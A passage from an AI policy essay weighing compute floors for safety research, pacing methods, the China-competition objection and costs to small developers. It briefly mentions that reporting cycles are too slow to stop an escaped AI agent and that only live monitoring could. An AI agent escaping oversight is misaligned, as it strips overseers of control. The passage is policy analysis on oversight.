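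Lifland supports the first three elements but disagrees with Amodei about how to slow development. Amodei would block training or release when a model reaches a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would instead limit research compute. The choice depends partly on whether one trusts measurements of a model's danger more than measurements of compute use. Assessors still disagree widely about how dangerous a model is, while the main difficulty with measuring compute use is stopping companies from disguising it.

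In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that a federal law should mostly leave states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. The second point is especially important for a compute floor, because a company that could defend itself in court by showing that it had used the required share of compute would have less reason to care whether its monitors worked.

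### Sacks, queues and gaming

David Sacks, an investor who formerly advised President Trump on AI, opposes creating an agency to approve models. He calls it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports three of his objections: models would wait in long queues for testing, the United States would fall behind China, and Anthropic would benefit from rules that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

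The first objection applies to rules that require approval before release. A slow agency could keep a useful model off the market for months, which might prolong the use of an older, less safe one. A compute floor or a disclosure rule wouldn't cause this delay, because a company can release a model while the auditor checks last month's records. A government worried about delays therefore has some reason to prefer rules about compute to approval rules.

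Kahn replies that many industries remain competitive under safety regulation. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, though all of them must follow food safety rules. He grants that large chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison supports having some rules, but a restaurant inspection takes much less time than testing an advanced AI model.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, sees more promise in slowing AI development but doubts that anyone has worked out how to do it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes three methods:

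- Input limits restrict the resources, such as compute, that go into improving AI.
- Safety gates stop development until a company meets a safety standard.
- Speed limits restrict how much progress companies can make in a given time.

Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving more of Meta's compute from research to inference, and that Sacks has similarly argued for putting compute into products instead of AI that improves itself. Shifting compute towards customers can therefore appeal to people who dislike safety regulation. But Leicht thinks companies could game input limits fairly easily, and that a lasting policy needs all three methods in sequence.

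Leicht's doubts weaken the case for relying on a compute floor alone, but not the case for working out the details now. He expects that politicians will eventually want to slow AI development, perhaps after another serious incident. If no better method is ready, they may close a company or order it to use all of its compute for customers, which would end its safety research along with its capability research.

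Leicht also worries about what could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027, when models may improve very quickly. SB 53's summaries of internal risk normally arrive every three months, and Illinois's audits will come once a year. Reports every two weeks would suit the pace of development better, but they would still be far too slow to stop an escaped agent, which only a live monitor can do.

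### Whether American limits would help China

Sacks's warning about China is the most common objection to restricting American companies. If they have to slow down and Chinese companies don't, China could take the lead, and the world's most powerful models might have weaker safeguards than before.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, replies that America's main advantage is its stock of chips. American models are only a few months ahead, but the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If China used half of its compute for research, the United States could match that amount and still have 17 times as much left for everything else. (With 9 units against 1, each side uses 0.5 for research, which leaves 8.5 against 0.5.)

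Parrack also questions how much time companies would lose by going slower. Pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and better safeguards might have prevented some of these delays. Going slower would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, which matters because a lead is worth little if a foreign government can steal the model that provides it.

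The more capability research a rule takes away, the stronger the China objection is. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That speed advantage is close to the square root of 3.5, which fits Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of compute. The table applies this relationship to Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, which uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, and assumes that its Chinese rival uses the same share.

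| Rule for the American company | Share for capability research | Research speed compared with the Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 1.87 times |
| Five percentage points move to safety | 59% | 1.80 times |
| Safety rises from 8% to 25% of compute | 47% | 1.60 times |
| Capability research capped at 15% | 15% | 0.91 times |

A rule that required good monitoring would barely change the American company's advantage. Even a 25 percent share for safety would leave it well ahead, but the 15 percent cap would make it slightly slower than its rival. The objection is therefore weak against most rules on safety compute and much stronger against a cap meant to slow development substantially.

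These figures leave out several things. Lifland and colleagues argue that a cap might also slow Chinese companies, because they learn from American models. Parrack considers two possibilities that would favor China instead. China might pool its chips while American companies could not, or controls on exporting chips to China might fail. The first possibility weakens the nine-to-one comparison, because the American chips belong to rival companies. China could put all of its chips behind one project, while no single American company has close to nine times China's compute.

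Kahn notes that China's rules on data labelling and identifying AI-generated content are stricter than America's. But those rules address different dangers, so they don't show that China would copy a limit on research compute.

### Small developers

The thresholds in the three state laws exempt most small companies from the heaviest duties. Amodei told critics that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. The size limits in Anthropic's June proposal are consistent with this.

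Even with a threshold, fixed costs would be a heavier burden for companies just above it than for the largest ones. If logging, reporting and auditing cost $5 million a year whatever a company's size, they would take 1 percent of revenue from a company earning $500 million and less than a hundredth of a percent from one earning $65 billion. A compute floor is fairer in this respect, because a company with fewer chips has to set aside fewer of them. Legislators could reduce the fixed costs by requiring only a simple annual report at first from companies that have just crossed the threshold, and by letting several of them use the same tested classifier.

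Exempting small companies is also risky, because a company with little revenue can host a powerful downloadable model, and its customers can do as much harm with that model as with one from a large developer. For monitoring, a threshold based on what the model can do and how many people use it would make more sense. For safety research, a threshold based on total compute is more reasonable, since a company with few chips can't do much research.

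### Rules that add paperwork but not safety

Amodei's old worry about low-value compliance work still applies to the laws that Anthropic later supported. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, the company can pass more easily by promising less. Illinois's audits could therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. A regulator could counter this by requiring every framework to include a few minimum promises, such as live monitoring of agents that can reach the internet.

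Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, if they describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. This exception is necessary because some details would help attackers. But when a company removes those details from its framework, the public may learn only that it uses "appropriate" safeguards.

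A compute rule would create paperwork. Engineers would have to record the purpose of many thousands of jobs, and safety researchers might spend time defending how they classified an experiment. Much of the logging can be automated, and companies presumably already track who uses their chips so they can plan budgets. Most of the extra work would be classifying jobs and answering auditors' questions, so a rule could limit that work to the jobs that use the most compute.

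An auditor who read only Anthropic's policy and risk report would probably have missed that its contractor chats were unprotected. An audit should therefore also test the safeguards on the systems where they are supposed to run.
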